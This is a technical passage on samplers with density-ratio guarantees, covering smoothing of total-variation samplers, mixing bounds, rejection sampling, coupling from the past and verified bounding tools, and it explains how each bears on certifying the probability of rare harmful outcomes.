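A density ratio bounded from above and below is the best guarantee we could ask of a sampler. It limits p in both directions and still holds after conditioning on rare evidence. Known algorithms achieve it for log-concave targets on bounded convex sets, with running time that grows polynomially with the dimension. One approach adds noise to the output of an extremely accurate sampler, and another relies on a proof that a Markov chain converges from every possible starting point.

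Convergence in total variation doesn't guarantee a finite max-divergence, even on a bounded set. The Dikin walk is a Markov chain for polytopes (convex sets with flat faces) that takes smaller steps near the boundary. It converges in total variation to a uniform target. But Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2022), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, point out that after any number of steps there is still a small region near the boundary that the walk cannot have reached. The target-first max-divergence is therefore infinite however long the walk runs, because the sampler gives zero probability to a region where the target has positive probability.

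### Smoothing a total-variation guarantee

Mangoubi and Vishnoi repair this with a short algorithm that takes draws from an existing sampler as its input. The target lives on a convex set K that contains a ball of radius r around the origin and lies inside a ball of radius R. Its log-density changes by at most L per unit of distance. Write ρ for the input sampler's distribution, δ for its total-variation distance from π, and μ for the distribution of the final output. The algorithm is:

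1. Draw a point θ from ρ.
2. Draw ξ uniformly from the unit ball and compute Z = θ + Δrξ, where Δ is a small positive number.
3. Stretch the result away from the origin: θ̂ = Z/(1 − Δ).
4. If θ̂ lies in K, output it with probability ½. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If δ is small enough, the density ratio between μ and π lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε everywhere in K, so p ≤ e^ε · q for every event. The algorithm needs at most three attempts on average. If it hasn't finished after a set maximum number of attempts, it outputs a uniform draw from the ball of radius r. This happens so rarely that it hardly affects the ratio.

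The random displacement smooths out narrow gaps and spikes. Suppose the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the input sampler never lands in one particular interval of length 10⁻⁶. The total-variation distance is only 10⁻⁶, but if harm means landing in that interval, the reported probability of harm is 0. Adding a uniform displacement between −0.001 and 0.001 replaces the density at each point in the gap with the average density over a window of width 0.002. The gap takes up only a two-thousandth of that window, so the reported probability becomes 99.95% of the true one. Similarly, a spike that puts a millionth of the mass on a single point becomes a bump of width 0.002 where the density is 0.05% too high.

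Displacement alone makes the density too low near the boundary. At the corner of a ten-dimensional cube, only one in 2¹⁰ directions leads back into the cube, so the density there would fall to about a thousandth of its correct value. Stretching prevents this by ensuring that the average is always over a complete ball. Every θ̂ in K comes from a point Z = (1 − Δ)θ̂, and because K is convex and contains the ball of radius r, the ball of radius Δr around Z lies inside K. Stretching changes volumes by a factor of (1 − Δ)^d, where d is the dimension, so Δ has to be well below ε/d.

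### How accurate the input must be

For the smoothing to work, δ must be small compared with the mass of every ball of radius Δr, because otherwise the input sampler could miss an entire ball. The least likely ball may have a mass of only about (Δr/R)^d · e^(−LR). The first factor compares its volume with that of K, and the second allows for a low density there. The required accuracy is therefore exponentially small in the dimension. Mangoubi and Vishnoi state it, up to a constant, as

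δ ≤ ε · (R(d ln(R/r) + LR)² / (εr))^(−d) · e^(−LR).

For d = 10, R/r = 10, LR = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression in the large brackets is about 57,700, and its tenth power is about 4 × 10⁴⁷. With the other two factors included, δ has to be about 9 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

The constants in the proof make the requirement much stricter, about 7 × 10⁻⁸². Much of the difference comes from keeping the running time from revealing the data, which a harm check doesn't need. The algorithm is meant for differential privacy, where an attacker might learn something from how long it runs, so Mangoubi and Vishnoi make the number of attempts almost independent of the data. That is why step 4 rejects half of the acceptable points and Δ is so small. The parts of the proof that bound the density ratio would still work with δ around 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

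In theory, the best samplers for log-concave targets can reach the tiny total-variation distance required in a feasible number of steps, because that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In this example, the bound on the Dikin walk's steps is about seven times as large for δ = 7 × 10⁻⁸² as for δ = 0.01. On a real computer, however, rounding the walk's probabilities to double precision introduces errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ at each step, so meeting the requirement literally would take numbers with about 270 bits.

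The requirement is this strict because a total-variation bound does not restrict where the error is. Suppose instead that we bound W_∞, so that every draw from the input sampler is within a distance w of a matching draw from the target. After a uniform displacement of radius s, the density away from the boundary is at least (1 − w/s)^d · e^(−Ls) times the target's. In ten dimensions, setting w to a thousandth of s is enough to keep the first factor at 0.99. Mangoubi and Vishnoi consider this approach but reject it because the known methods would need a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε.

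### The running time

For a polytope with m faces, the Dikin walk needs on the order of

(m²d³ + m²dL²R²) · (LR + d ln((Rd + LRd)/(rε)))

steps. Each step takes one evaluation of the log-density and about md^(ω−1) arithmetic operations, where ω, currently about 2.37, is the exponent of matrix multiplication.

The best earlier method, from 2014, ran a random walk on a fine grid. A grid has finitely many cells, so once the total-variation error is well below the probability of the least likely cell, the density ratio is bounded. But the cells had to be narrower than about ε/(L√d), and a walk that moves one cell at a time takes many steps to cross the set. The bound was (d¹⁰ + d⁶L⁴R⁴)/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

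In the ten-dimensional example, if K is a box with 20 faces, the grid walk's bound is about 10¹² steps and the Dikin walk's is about 10⁸, ignoring constants. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the grid walk's bound by 10,000 and the Dikin walk's by only about 1.2.

This last improvement matters less for harm probabilities than for privacy. With ε = 1, p is at most about 2.7 times q, which is good enough for most certificates, and the factor 1/ε² is 1. The better dependence on the dimension matters more. Mangoubi and Vishnoi leave open whether the amount of computation has to grow polynomially with LR, since some total-variation samplers don't need a bound on L.

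### Mixing from every start

Kook and Zhang (2024), in *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d^3 membership queries*, obtain a ratio bound without changing the sampler's output. They use a known theorem about reversible chains. Let T_n be the largest total-variation distance between the target and the chain's distribution after n steps, over all possible starting points. If the starting distribution's density μ₀ is at most M times the target's, where M is at least 2, then after n steps

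|μ_n(x)/π(x) − 1| ≤ 2(M − 1) · T_n for every x.

To prove this, let g(x) = μ₀(x)/π(x) − 1 be the relative error at the start. It lies between −(M − 1) and M − 1, and its average under π is zero. Because the chain is reversible, the relative error at x after n steps equals the average of g over the chain's distribution n steps after starting from x. That distribution is within T_n of π in total variation, and the values of g span at most 2(M − 1), so the relative error at x is at most 2(M − 1) · T_n in absolute value.

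The theorem assumes only a sampler-first bound on the starting distribution, so that distribution could miss the harmful region altogether. It still bounds the output's density ratio on both sides. Suppose M = 1,000 and T_n = 0.001. The bound on the ratio's distance from 1 is then about 2, which is useless. Doubling the number of steps reduces T_n to roughly its square or less, here at most 4 × 10⁻⁶, which puts the ratio within 0.8% of 1. The lower side of this bound limits the separation distance and gives p ≤ 1.008q.

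### Sampling from a convex body

Kook and Zhang apply the theorem to the uniform distribution on a convex body K that contains the unit ball, where the algorithm can only check whether a given point lies in K. They use the proximal sampler, which adds Gaussian noise of variance h ≈ 1/d² to the current point, then tries Gaussian steps from the noisy point until one lands in K.

Bounding T_n requires a bound that holds from every starting point in K. After one round from any point, the sampler's density is at most a finite multiple of the target's, but that multiple can be enormous. For a Gaussian restricted to K, the paper's bound on it is 2^(d/2) · exp(5D²/h), where D is the diameter of K. With d = 10, D = 10 and h = 0.01, that is about e^50,000. If only a Poincaré inequality were known, the number of rounds would be proportional to the logarithm of this bound, about 50,000. A log-Sobolev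 inequality replaces that factor with its own logarithm, about 11.

A round may take a very long time from a bad start. At the tip of a narrow cone, for example, almost every attempt to return to K fails. The theorem still holds because it counts only completed rounds, and the actual run begins from a warm start, where attempts rarely fail. The older ball walk stays where it is after a failed attempt and counts that as a step, so the same argument could require exponentially many steps.

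From a start with density at most M times the target's, the total number of queries is about Md²D², up to logarithms. Since a uniform draw from the unit ball could make M exponentially large in d, Kook and Zhang reach the target through a sequence of bell curves restricted to K:

- The first bell curve has variance 1/d in each direction. A uniform draw from the unit ball is a good start for it, with M at most about √d.
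- The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/d at each stage until it reaches 1.
- After that it grows by a factor of 1 + σ²/(Λ²d), where σ² is the current variance and Λ is a measure of the body's size. When σ² reaches Λ²d, the bell curve is nearly flat across K, and the last stage samples from the uniform distribution.

Each bell curve's density is at most 1.65 times the next one's. The sampler's output at each stage has at most twice the density it should, so M is at most 3.3 at the next stage. These factors don't build up, because every stage reduces the ratio to 2 again. In 100 dimensions, it takes about 460 stages to reach a variance of 1. A stage takes about d²σ² queries, so later stages need more queries, but fewer stages are needed to double the variance. The total is about Λ²d³ queries. Kook and Zhang estimate that applying the smoothing algorithm to the best total-variation sampler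 instead would take at least d⁵ queries.

### Truncation and failed runs

The paper's final guarantee bounds the sampler-first max-divergence by ε, but the target-first max-divergence can be infinite. Before sampling, the algorithm cuts off any part of K further than Λ√d from the origin. This removes at most a fraction ε/3 of the volume, but the sampler gives the removed part probability zero. Kook and Zhang acknowledge that they therefore have no lower bound on μ/π. With ε = 0.1, a harm in the far corners of K could have a true probability of about 3% and a reported probability of 0.

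This is fairly easy to fix. Inside the part that remains, the ratio is bounded on both sides. If the algorithm cuts off at most a fraction c of the volume and the relative error inside is at most s, then

p ≤ q/(1 − s) + c.

Λ grows only with the logarithm of 1/c, so reducing c from 3% to 10⁻⁸ multiplies Λ² by about 20. For some bodies, the cutoff removes nothing. For example, the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ lies within √d of the origin, so the sampler covers all of it and the bound is two-sided.

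Failed runs cause a similar problem. If a return to K takes too many attempts, the algorithm stops without producing an output. This happens with probability at most η, which the user can choose. For a uniform target, removing the limit on attempts would make the expected number of attempts infinite. The probability density for the noise moving the point to y is proportional to the chance that one attempt from y lands in K, and the expected number of attempts from y is one over that chance. These factors cancel, so regions of equal volume contribute equally to the expected number of attempts, however far they are from K.

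Kook and Zhang remark that the runs that succeed still have the correct distribution. That is true of each return to K, given the point it starts from, but Kook and Vempala show that conditioning on the whole run succeeding introduces a small bias. Failures are more likely in some places than others, and an outcome at the tip of a narrow corner may be lost in almost every run that would have produced it. If μ is the distribution without a limit on attempts and μ̂ is the distribution of successful runs, then

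μ̂(A) ≤ μ(A)/(1 − η) and μ(A) ≤ μ̂(A) + η.

Kook and Vempala use the first inequality, which keeps a sampler-first guarantee nearly intact. A harm certificate needs the second inequality, which has an additive error of η. The unconditional output has the same problem, because up to η of the harmful outcomes' probability may have turned into "no answer".

A cautious user can count every failure as harm. The reported probability is then at least μ(A), which restores the upper bound on p. If failures are common, the certificate may still not show that the harm is rare. To certify a probability of one in a million, we would want η well below 10⁻⁶. The published bound on the expected number of queries is polylogarithmic, but it grows like the eighth power of ln(1/(ηε)). For ε = 0.1, reducing η from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ multiplies that factor by about 15,000.

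Kook and Vempala replace failure with a restart, so their sampler always produces an output. The output still follows μ̂, with the same bias, and a user who sees only the outputs can't tell how many runs failed. With η = 0.01, the resulting certificate for a rare harm is no better than one from a total-variation distance of 0.01. Recording the restarts and counting them as harm would fix this too. The smoothing algorithm of Mangoubi and Vishnoi avoids this problem because their proof bounds the density ratio of the accepted points themselves.

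### Unbounded spaces

On an unbounded space, T_n usually never becomes small. For the Langevin diffusion with a standard normal target, getting within 0.01 in total variation takes time about 5.8 when started at 8 and about 17.5 when started at a million. The time grows logarithmically with the starting distance, so no finite time works for every start. Kook and Zhang say this is why the theorem had been hard to apply to most samplers. The guarantee itself can also fail, as it did for the earlier diffusion started at the target's peak, which had an infinite target-first max-divergence at every finite time.

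Recent work extends the guarantees to more targets, mostly by making the space bounded again. *Faster logconcave sampling from a cold start in high dimension* (2025) proves log-Sobolev bounds for log-concave distributions with bounded support and relaxes the warm-start requirement for uniform and restricted Gaussian targets. *A unified complexity bound for logconcave sampling* (2026) uses such a bound to obtain a max-divergence guarantee for log-concave targets in general, from a start with a bounded density ratio. It adds an extra coordinate to the target and truncates the result before sampling. As with the convex bodies, truncation leaves a region the sampler never visits, so a harm certificate would have to add that region's probability to the bound.

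*Constrained and Composite Sampling via Proximal Sampler* (2026) covers more than uniform distributions on a constrained set, but its guarantees are for Rényi divergences of finite order. None of these results guarantees a finite target-first max-divergence for an arbitrary log-concave target on an unbounded space.

### What real posteriors lack

Bounded support may be the easiest assumption to satisfy, since we can choose a prior that restricts every parameter to a finite range. The steepness of the log-density, L, is harder to control. A posterior's log-density is a sum with one term per observation, so L tends to grow in proportion to the amount of data. In the ten-dimensional example, increasing LR from 1 to 100 makes the smoothing algorithm's bound about 200 times as large. For large LR, the bound grows like the cube of LR.

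Having several peaks is a more serious problem, because both conversions to a ratio bound start from a total-variation guarantee, and a chain that rarely crosses between peaks takes a very long time to reach that accuracy. Neither conversion itself requires a single peak. The smoothing algorithm needs a convex set and a limit on the slope of the log-density, and the theorem about reversible chains needs neither.

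The same is true of discrete theories, which have no boundary or tail to worry about. On a finite set, Mangoubi and Vishnoi note, a chain reaches a max-divergence of ε in a number of steps proportional to

(1/γ) · ln(N / (ε · π_min)),

where N is the number of states, π_min is the probability of the least likely one, and γ is the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the chain forgets its start. For strings of 300 zeros and ones, N is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even if the least likely string has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the logarithm for ε = 0.1 is only about 440. With γ = 0.001, that is 440,000 steps, which is quite practical. But if two large groups of plausible theories are so different that the chain moves between them only once in 10²⁰ steps, γ is around 10⁻²⁰ and the calculation is out of reach.

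We also need to know these constants before we can use the guarantees. Underestimating LR or overestimating γ invalidates the guarantee, while errors in the other direction only waste computation. Testing the sampler would not reveal an invalid guarantee, because no feasible number of draws could confirm a total-variation distance of 10⁻⁴⁹. The accuracy has to come from a theorem with explicit constants, and most of the published running times omit them.

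## Exact sampling and checked density-ratio bounds

If we can prove a density-ratio bound with an explicit constant and can calculate the ratio at any point, we can use the approximating distribution to make exact draws from the target.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling requires π(x) ≤ M · μ(x) for every x, which is the same as a target-first max-divergence of at most ln M. It works as follows:

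1. Draw x from μ.
2. Output x with probability π(x) / (M · μ(x)). Otherwise, return to step 1.

The bound keeps the acceptance probability in step 2 at or below 1. The density for proposing x and then accepting it is μ(x) · π(x) / (M · μ(x)) = π(x)/M, so the outputs follow π exactly. *Refined α-Divergence Variational Inference via Rejection Sampling* (2019) notes that each output takes M proposals on average.

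When the draws are exact, the only computational error comes from having a limited number of them. About three million draws with no harmful outcomes would show, at 95% confidence, that p is below one in a million. With M = 10, producing those draws takes about 30 million proposals. If we already know q, we can use the bound p ≤ 10q without any draws.

We can't correct the approximate samplers with ratio bounds this way, because after many steps of a Markov chain, μ(x) is a sum over all the paths that lead to x, which nobody can calculate. Rejection sampling therefore usually starts from a simple μ, such as a bell curve.

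For a posterior, we can't calculate π(x), only the prior times the likelihood, π̃(x) = Z · π(x). But we can sample from π without knowing Z. If π̃(x) ≤ C · μ(x) everywhere, we draw x from μ and accept it with probability π̃(x) / (C · μ(x)), and the accepted draws follow π exactly. The acceptance rate is Z/C, so M = C/Z. For example, the target in *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) is a posterior over simplified physical models, restricted to those that pass a stability test. The sampler draws from the unrestricted posterior and discards the models that fail. The fraction it keeps is the normalising constant, and M is one divided by that fraction.

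*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that the outputs no longer follow the target if M is too small. At some points, the acceptance probability in step 2 would then have to exceed 1. Even accepting every proposal there leaves those points with too little probability. For the earlier two-peak target, with 1% of its mass around 10, a sampler with a standard normal μ and M = 2 accepts a healthy share of its proposals, about half. But it gives the event "above 7" a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻¹², when the true value is about 0.01.

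We can't determine how large M should be from a total-variation bound. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) bounds the number of proposals needed for a given accuracy in terms of various divergences, and the bound is vacuous when we control only total variation.

### Proving a value of M

To prove that some M is valid, we need an upper bound on π̃(x)/μ(x) over the whole space and a lower bound on Z. *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) gets both from a density U with π̃ ≤ c_U · U everywhere and a density L with π̃ ≥ c_L · L everywhere. Integrating the second inequality gives Z ≥ c_L, so M = c_U/c_L is valid if we propose from U. *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) uses the same reasoning to show that an upper envelope with total mass at most 2Z guarantees a density ratio of at most 2.

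The upper limit on π̃/μ is harder to trust than the lower limit on Z. If we overlook a peak of the target, the lower limit is still valid, because the peak only adds to Z. But the upper limit has to hold at every point, including points we didn't check, so proving it requires a mathematical argument about the whole space.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose a quantity x has a standard normal prior, and an instrument that occasionally makes large errors gives a reading of 3. The likelihood is 1/(1 + (x − 3)²), scaled so that its maximum is 1. We propose from the prior, so π̃/μ is the likelihood and C = 1.

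Z is the average likelihood under the prior, and we can bound it by hand. For positive u, the average of 1/u is at least 1 divided by the average of u. Here u = 1 + (x − 3)², which averages 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, so Z is at least 1/11. This proves that M = 11 is valid, so p ≤ 11q for every event. Numerical integration gives Z ≈ 0.136, so the smallest valid M is about 7.3. If harm means a value above 4.75, then q is one in a million, the certified upper bound on p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the true p is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

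When the highest likelihood is 1, proposing from the prior gives M = 1/Z, so informative data mean many proposals for each accepted sample. In the earlier example of three quantities, each measured with a standard error one hundredth of its prior standard deviation, M is about a million.

Some simple models have no finite C. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) gives a program that observes a value of exactly 0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance. The likelihood grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. If the variance has a gamma prior with shape parameter ½ or less, the prior puts so much mass near zero that Z is infinite and no posterior exists.

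### Growth with dimension

M usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the target is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the proposal is 10% wider in every direction, M is 1.1ᵈ. That is 2.6 in 10 dimensions, about 14,000 in 100 and 2.5 × 10⁴¹ in 1,000. If the proposal is even slightly narrower than the target, M is infinite.

The gap between the smallest valid M and the M we can prove grows in the same way. With ten independent quantities, each observed as in the one-dimensional example, the smallest valid M is about 450 million, but the simple argument for Z only lets us prove that 26 billion is valid. Since the quantities are independent, we could sample them one at a time, with about 73 proposals in total, but most posteriors can't be split this way. Kook and Zhang avoid this growth with their sequence of bell curves, but their output is only approximate.

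### Coupling from the past

Propp and Wilson introduced another exact method in 1996. Coupling from the past doesn't need a bound on the density ratio, or any knowledge of how fast a Markov chain converges. For a chain with finitely many states, it produces exact draws from the stationary distribution. *Inference for Belief Networks Using Coupling From the Past* (2013) explains the procedure:

1. Choose a starting time in the past, such as one step before time 0, and start a copy of the chain from every possible state.
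2. Run all the copies up to time 0, using the same random number for every copy at each step. Copies that meet stay together from then on.
3. If all the copies are in the same state at time 0, output that state.
4. Otherwise, start again from further back, for example twice as far. Draw new random numbers for the added steps, but reuse the old ones for the steps already simulated.

If a chain had been running forever, its state at time 0 would follow the stationary distribution. Whatever state that chain was in at our starting time, it would reach the same output as our copies, so the output is an exact draw from the stationary distribution.

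Exact sampling depends on the direction of time. Suppose a chain has two states, "safe" and "harm". From "safe", it moves to "harm" with probability ½ and otherwise stays. From "harm", it always returns to "safe". The stationary probability of harm is ⅓. We can start one copy of the chain in each state and use the same coin flip to move both at each step. Tails puts both copies in "safe", and heads makes them swap states. If we ran the copies forwards and stopped when they met, they would always meet in "safe", so we would report a harm probability of 0.

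Coupling from the past outputs "harm" if the number of heads since the last tails is odd, which has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. If we doubled the starting distance each time but drew all the random numbers afresh instead of reusing the earlier ones, the probability of "harm" would be only 1/6.

We can't follow every state for strings of 300 zeros and ones, because that would take 2 × 10⁹⁰ copies of the chain. But for some chains, we can order the states so that every step preserves the order. Then we only have to follow the lowest and highest states, because all the others stay between them. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. Its lowest state has every magnet down, and its highest has every magnet up. *The Random-Cluster Model* applies the same idea to random networks,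 starting from the network with every edge closed and the one with every edge open.

*Exact Sampling for the Ising Model at all Temperatures* (2010) states that the method is efficient if the chain preserves such an order and converges quickly. According to *Layered Multishift Coupling for use in Perfect Sampling Algorithms*, running time gives little reason to avoid an exact method for such chains.

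If the chain rarely crosses between two peaks, the copies take a very long time to meet. The sampler outputs nothing until they do, so it is slow in cases where an ordinary sampler would be wrong. The user has to let every run finish, though, because abandoning slow runs can bias the results. In the two-state example, someone who gave up after looking back one step would only ever see "safe".

A posterior over theories of the world is unlikely to have a suitable order. For example, if either of two faults could explain an alarm, evidence for one makes the other less likely, so raising one part of the state lowers another.

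### Bounding probabilities without a sampler

A probabilistic program makes random choices and can condition on observations, so it can describe both a prior and the data. Several tools analyse such a program and prove bounds on an event's probability without drawing samples.

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, replace each random number with a set of intervals. For each combination of intervals, interval arithmetic gives a range for the program's result and a range for the likelihood. Multiplying each combination's probability by its highest likelihood, and adding up the combinations that might produce A, gives an upper limit a on the unnormalised probability of A. The lowest likelihoods similarly give a lower limit b for the complement of A. Then

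p ≤ a / (a + b).

If a is tiny compared with b, so is the bound, so the method can in principle certify very rare events.

Their tool, GuBPI, can handle recursion and continuous distributions. In one example, a lost pedestrian starts up to 3 km from home and wanders at random until reaching it, and a step counter then shows about 1.1 km. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as implemented in the software Pyro, gave a wrong distribution for the starting point. GuBPI proved this in 84 minutes, while a standard statistical test of the sampler was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

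On 18 queries about small programs, most of the intervals are about 0.0001 wide, but one runs from 0.868 to 0.967. The smallest upper limit is 0.0001, so none of these results would be enough to show that a probability is as low as one in a million. Narrower intervals take more computation, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of random variables.

No tool can follow every path through an unbounded loop. If the unexplored paths have total probability c and there are no observations, they add at most c to the probability of A. With observations, the likelihoods on those paths may have no upper limit, and then there is no finite bound on what they add. *Parallelizable Feynman-Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2026) has the same restriction, since its theorem gives only a lower bound for a quantity without a finite maximum.

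*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) gives much tighter bounds for programs whose variables are whole numbers. Its tool, Diabolo, searches for a bounding distribution that shrinks by at least a constant factor c < 1 with every pass through a loop, so all the remaining passes together contribute at most 1/(1 − c) times that distribution. This also bounds the tail, which falls exponentially.

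Diabolo found bounds of this kind for 37 of 43 test programs, in at most 3 seconds each. The programs had 1 to 14 variables and 3 to 48 statements. Diabolo checks its solutions with exact fractions, so rounding can't invalidate them. For a program with two variables and nine statements, it took 0.61 seconds to show that one variable's expected value, which is 4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰, is at most 1.489 × 10⁻⁹. That variable can't be negative, so the probability that it is 1 or more is also at most 1.489 × 10⁻⁹. A harm certificate needs this kind of relative accuracy. Computing tight bounds can take longer, and Diabolo doesn't always find them. For a random walk in three dimensions, it took almost five minutes to place an expected value between 9.4 and 685,000.

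*Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covers programs without observations. One of its examples is a race to position 100 between a tortoise that starts at 40 and a hare that starts at 0. Each round, the tortoise moves one unit and the hare jumps two units with probability ½. The paper bounds the hare's chance of winning by looking for a function of the two positions that is never negative, is at least 1 whenever the hare has won, and never increases on average from one round to the next. The function's value at the start is then an upper bound on the hare's chance.

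Their algorithm finds the best exponential of a linear expression and proves a bound of 1.524 × 10⁻⁷. The hare needs at least 50 jumps in 59 rounds, which has an exact probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound is about six times the exact probability. On other programs, the algorithm proves bounds as small as 10⁻⁶⁵⁵, in less than two seconds each. It requires the program's conditions and updates to be linear, and for the tests its designers worked out by hand which values the variables can reach.

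Programs that combine observations with questions about a whole run are harder. In *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a condition holds throughout a run, or recurs forever, given some evidence. They test five small programs with unbounded loops. For a posterior probability of about 0.40, they prove a lower bound of 0.26 and an upper bound of 0.71. Computing the unconditional probabilities behind such bounds took between 17 minutes and 8 hours. The tool relies on a solver that rounds its numbers, and some of the tool's lower bounds are slightly above the simulated probability.

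These tools could already certify a bound on the probability of a rare harm in a small protocol or control program, but they are far from being able to handle a world model with thousands of continuous unknowns.

### Machine-checked samplers

A proof that a sampler is exact doesn't help if the code contains a mistake. For example, Saad and Lee (2025), in *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees*, cite Mironov's finding that rounding in common software for generating Laplace noise can destroy the differential privacy guarantee.

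One remedy is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, which uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that its code for discrete Laplace and discrete Gaussian noise samples from the stated distributions. The proof let the developers optimise the code aggressively, and it runs faster than an existing implementation of the discrete Gaussian.

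Zar, from *Formally Verified Samplers From Probabilistic Programs With Loops and Conditioning* (2022), is more general. It produces verified samplers for discrete programs with loops and observations. Saad and Lee note that it uses fractions of unlimited precision, which avoids rounding but takes more computation.

If the random bits are perfect, μ equals π for these samplers, so a harm probability calculated from μ has no sampling bias. However, the distributions are simple. To verify a sampler for a complicated posterior, someone would first have to find an exact method that is fast enough to run.

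### The Pareto k̂ diagnostic

Most people who approximate a posterior have no proof of a ratio bound. If μ has a simple formula, they can still calculate π̃(x)/μ(x) at each of their draws and look at how the largest values behave. The statistic k̂ is the estimated shape parameter of a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the largest ratios. When the shape parameter k is positive, the distribution's tail falls like a power law, and its moments are finite only for orders below 1/k. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) explains that a positive k̂ can therefore be used to estimate that the target-first Rényi divergence is finite for orders below 1/k̂, while a negative k̂ suggests that the ratio is bounded.

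*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends warning the user if k̂ is above 0.7, because estimates that weight the draws by their ratios are then unreliable. These estimates are very stable when k̂ is below ⅓.

A low k̂ proves little about rare events, although a high one is a good reason to distrust an approximation. This is because k depends only on which orders of the Rényi divergence are finite, not on how large the divergence is. For the earlier sampler whose standard deviation is 10% too small, the divergence is finite for orders below 5.26, so k is 0.19, well below ⅓. Yet the sampler makes a one-in-a-million event sixteen times too rare.

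More seriously, k̂ depends only on the places where draws have landed. Suppose the sampler is again a standard normal, and it misses a narrow peak at 10 that has standard deviation 0.1 and holds 1% of the target's mass. Within six standard deviations of the sampler's centre, the ratio is 0.99 to more than 300 decimal places. Since we don't know Z, we can't tell this from the constant ratio of 1 that a perfect sampler would have. It would take about 10¹⁹ draws to get one above 9.

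*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* also suggests calculating k̂ for the particular quantity of interest, which here would be the ratio on A and 0 elsewhere. If no draw has landed in A, all the values are 0 and k̂ cannot be estimated. Beutner and colleagues have the same concern about the statistical test they compared with GuBPI, because any fixed number of samples may miss an error in a region of very low probability.

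### Finite precision

A computer has only finitely many random bits. If a program uses k of them, it has 2ᵏ equally likely inputs, so the probability of every event is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. An event whose true probability is below 2⁻ᵏ gets either 0 or at least 2⁻ᵏ. The smallest nonzero probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 32 bits and about 10⁻¹⁶ for 53 bits.

A common way to draw from a normal distribution is to take a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and apply the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 53 bits, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁵³, which corresponds to 8.2 standard deviations. The program cannot produce a larger value, so it gives the event "above 9" a probability of 0 instead of 10⁻¹⁹. The event "above 8" is also slightly too rare, with probability 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, because only five of the possible inputs produce it. With 32 bits, the limit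 is 6.2 standard deviations.

Saad and Lee find similar limits in real software. The GNU Scientific Library's exponential generator, with mean 1, never returns a value above 22.18, although a true exponential variable exceeds 22.18 with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody can feasibly compute the range of the library's normal generators, let alone their exact distribution.

They instead specify the distribution by a program for its cumulative probabilities and build a generator that matches that program exactly. In single precision, this gives normal values between −14.17 and 5.42. The range is lopsided because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. Using the probability of exceeding x for the upper half raises the upper limit to 14.17. The library's own generators are faster, typically by a factor of about six.

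Rounding also affects the accept-or-reject step. A program usually accepts a proposal if a uniform random number is below the acceptance probability. If that probability is positive but less than 2⁻⁵³, and the generator can return 0, the program accepts with probability 2⁻⁵³, which is too often. If the generator excludes 0, the program never accepts, and any harm at that point never appears in the output. We can avoid both errors by comparing the two numbers one binary digit at a time and drawing new bits only until they differ, which takes two bits on average. As in lattice signatures, the program can then get more precision by doing more computation, but it also has to calculate the digits of the acceptance probability correctly.

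## How additive accuracy can be made sufficient

A total-variation bound of ε leaves any probability below ε undetermined, but users of many samplers can lower ε by running the algorithm for longer. Suppose the acceptable probability of harm is one in a million. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the true probability p and the reported probability q satisfy p ≤ q + 10⁻⁷, so p is within the limit whenever q is at most 9 × 10⁻⁷. This argument doesn't involve density ratios, Rényi orders or the direction of a divergence. It also needs far less accuracy than converting a total-variation bound into a density-ratio bound, which required an error of around 10⁻⁸² in ten dimensions. If the extra accuracy takes little extra computation, lowering ε solves most of the problems with additive errors.

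### The cost of a smaller error

*Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts* calls a sampler low-accuracy if the computation it needs grows like a power of 1/ε, and high-accuracy if that computation grows like a power of ln(1/ε). Reducing ε from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹² multiplies 1/ε by 10¹⁰ but ln(1/ε) only by six.

Low-accuracy samplers, such as the Langevin algorithm, have a bias that shrinks only with the step size, so greater accuracy requires more, smaller steps. High-accuracy samplers have the target as their exact stationary distribution. Their only error comes from stopping after finitely many steps, and it typically shrinks by a constant factor over each fixed number of steps. Lovász and Vempala, in *Fast Algorithms for Logconcave Functions*, quote a theorem of Aldous and Diaconis that if the distance to the target is below ¼ after m₀ steps from every start, it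 is below 2^(−m/m₀) after m steps. Reaching an error of 10⁻² then takes about 7m₀ steps, and reaching 10⁻¹² takes about 40m₀.

The table gives rates for several samplers. The first three rows are for strongly log-concave targets, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of f = −ln π. The last row is for the uniform distribution on a convex body, where Λ is the distribution's largest variance in any direction. All the rates except the first hold from a warm start.

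| Sampler | Growth in cost | Factor from ε = 10⁻² to 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Underdamped Langevin | κ^(3/2) · √d / ε | 10¹⁰ |
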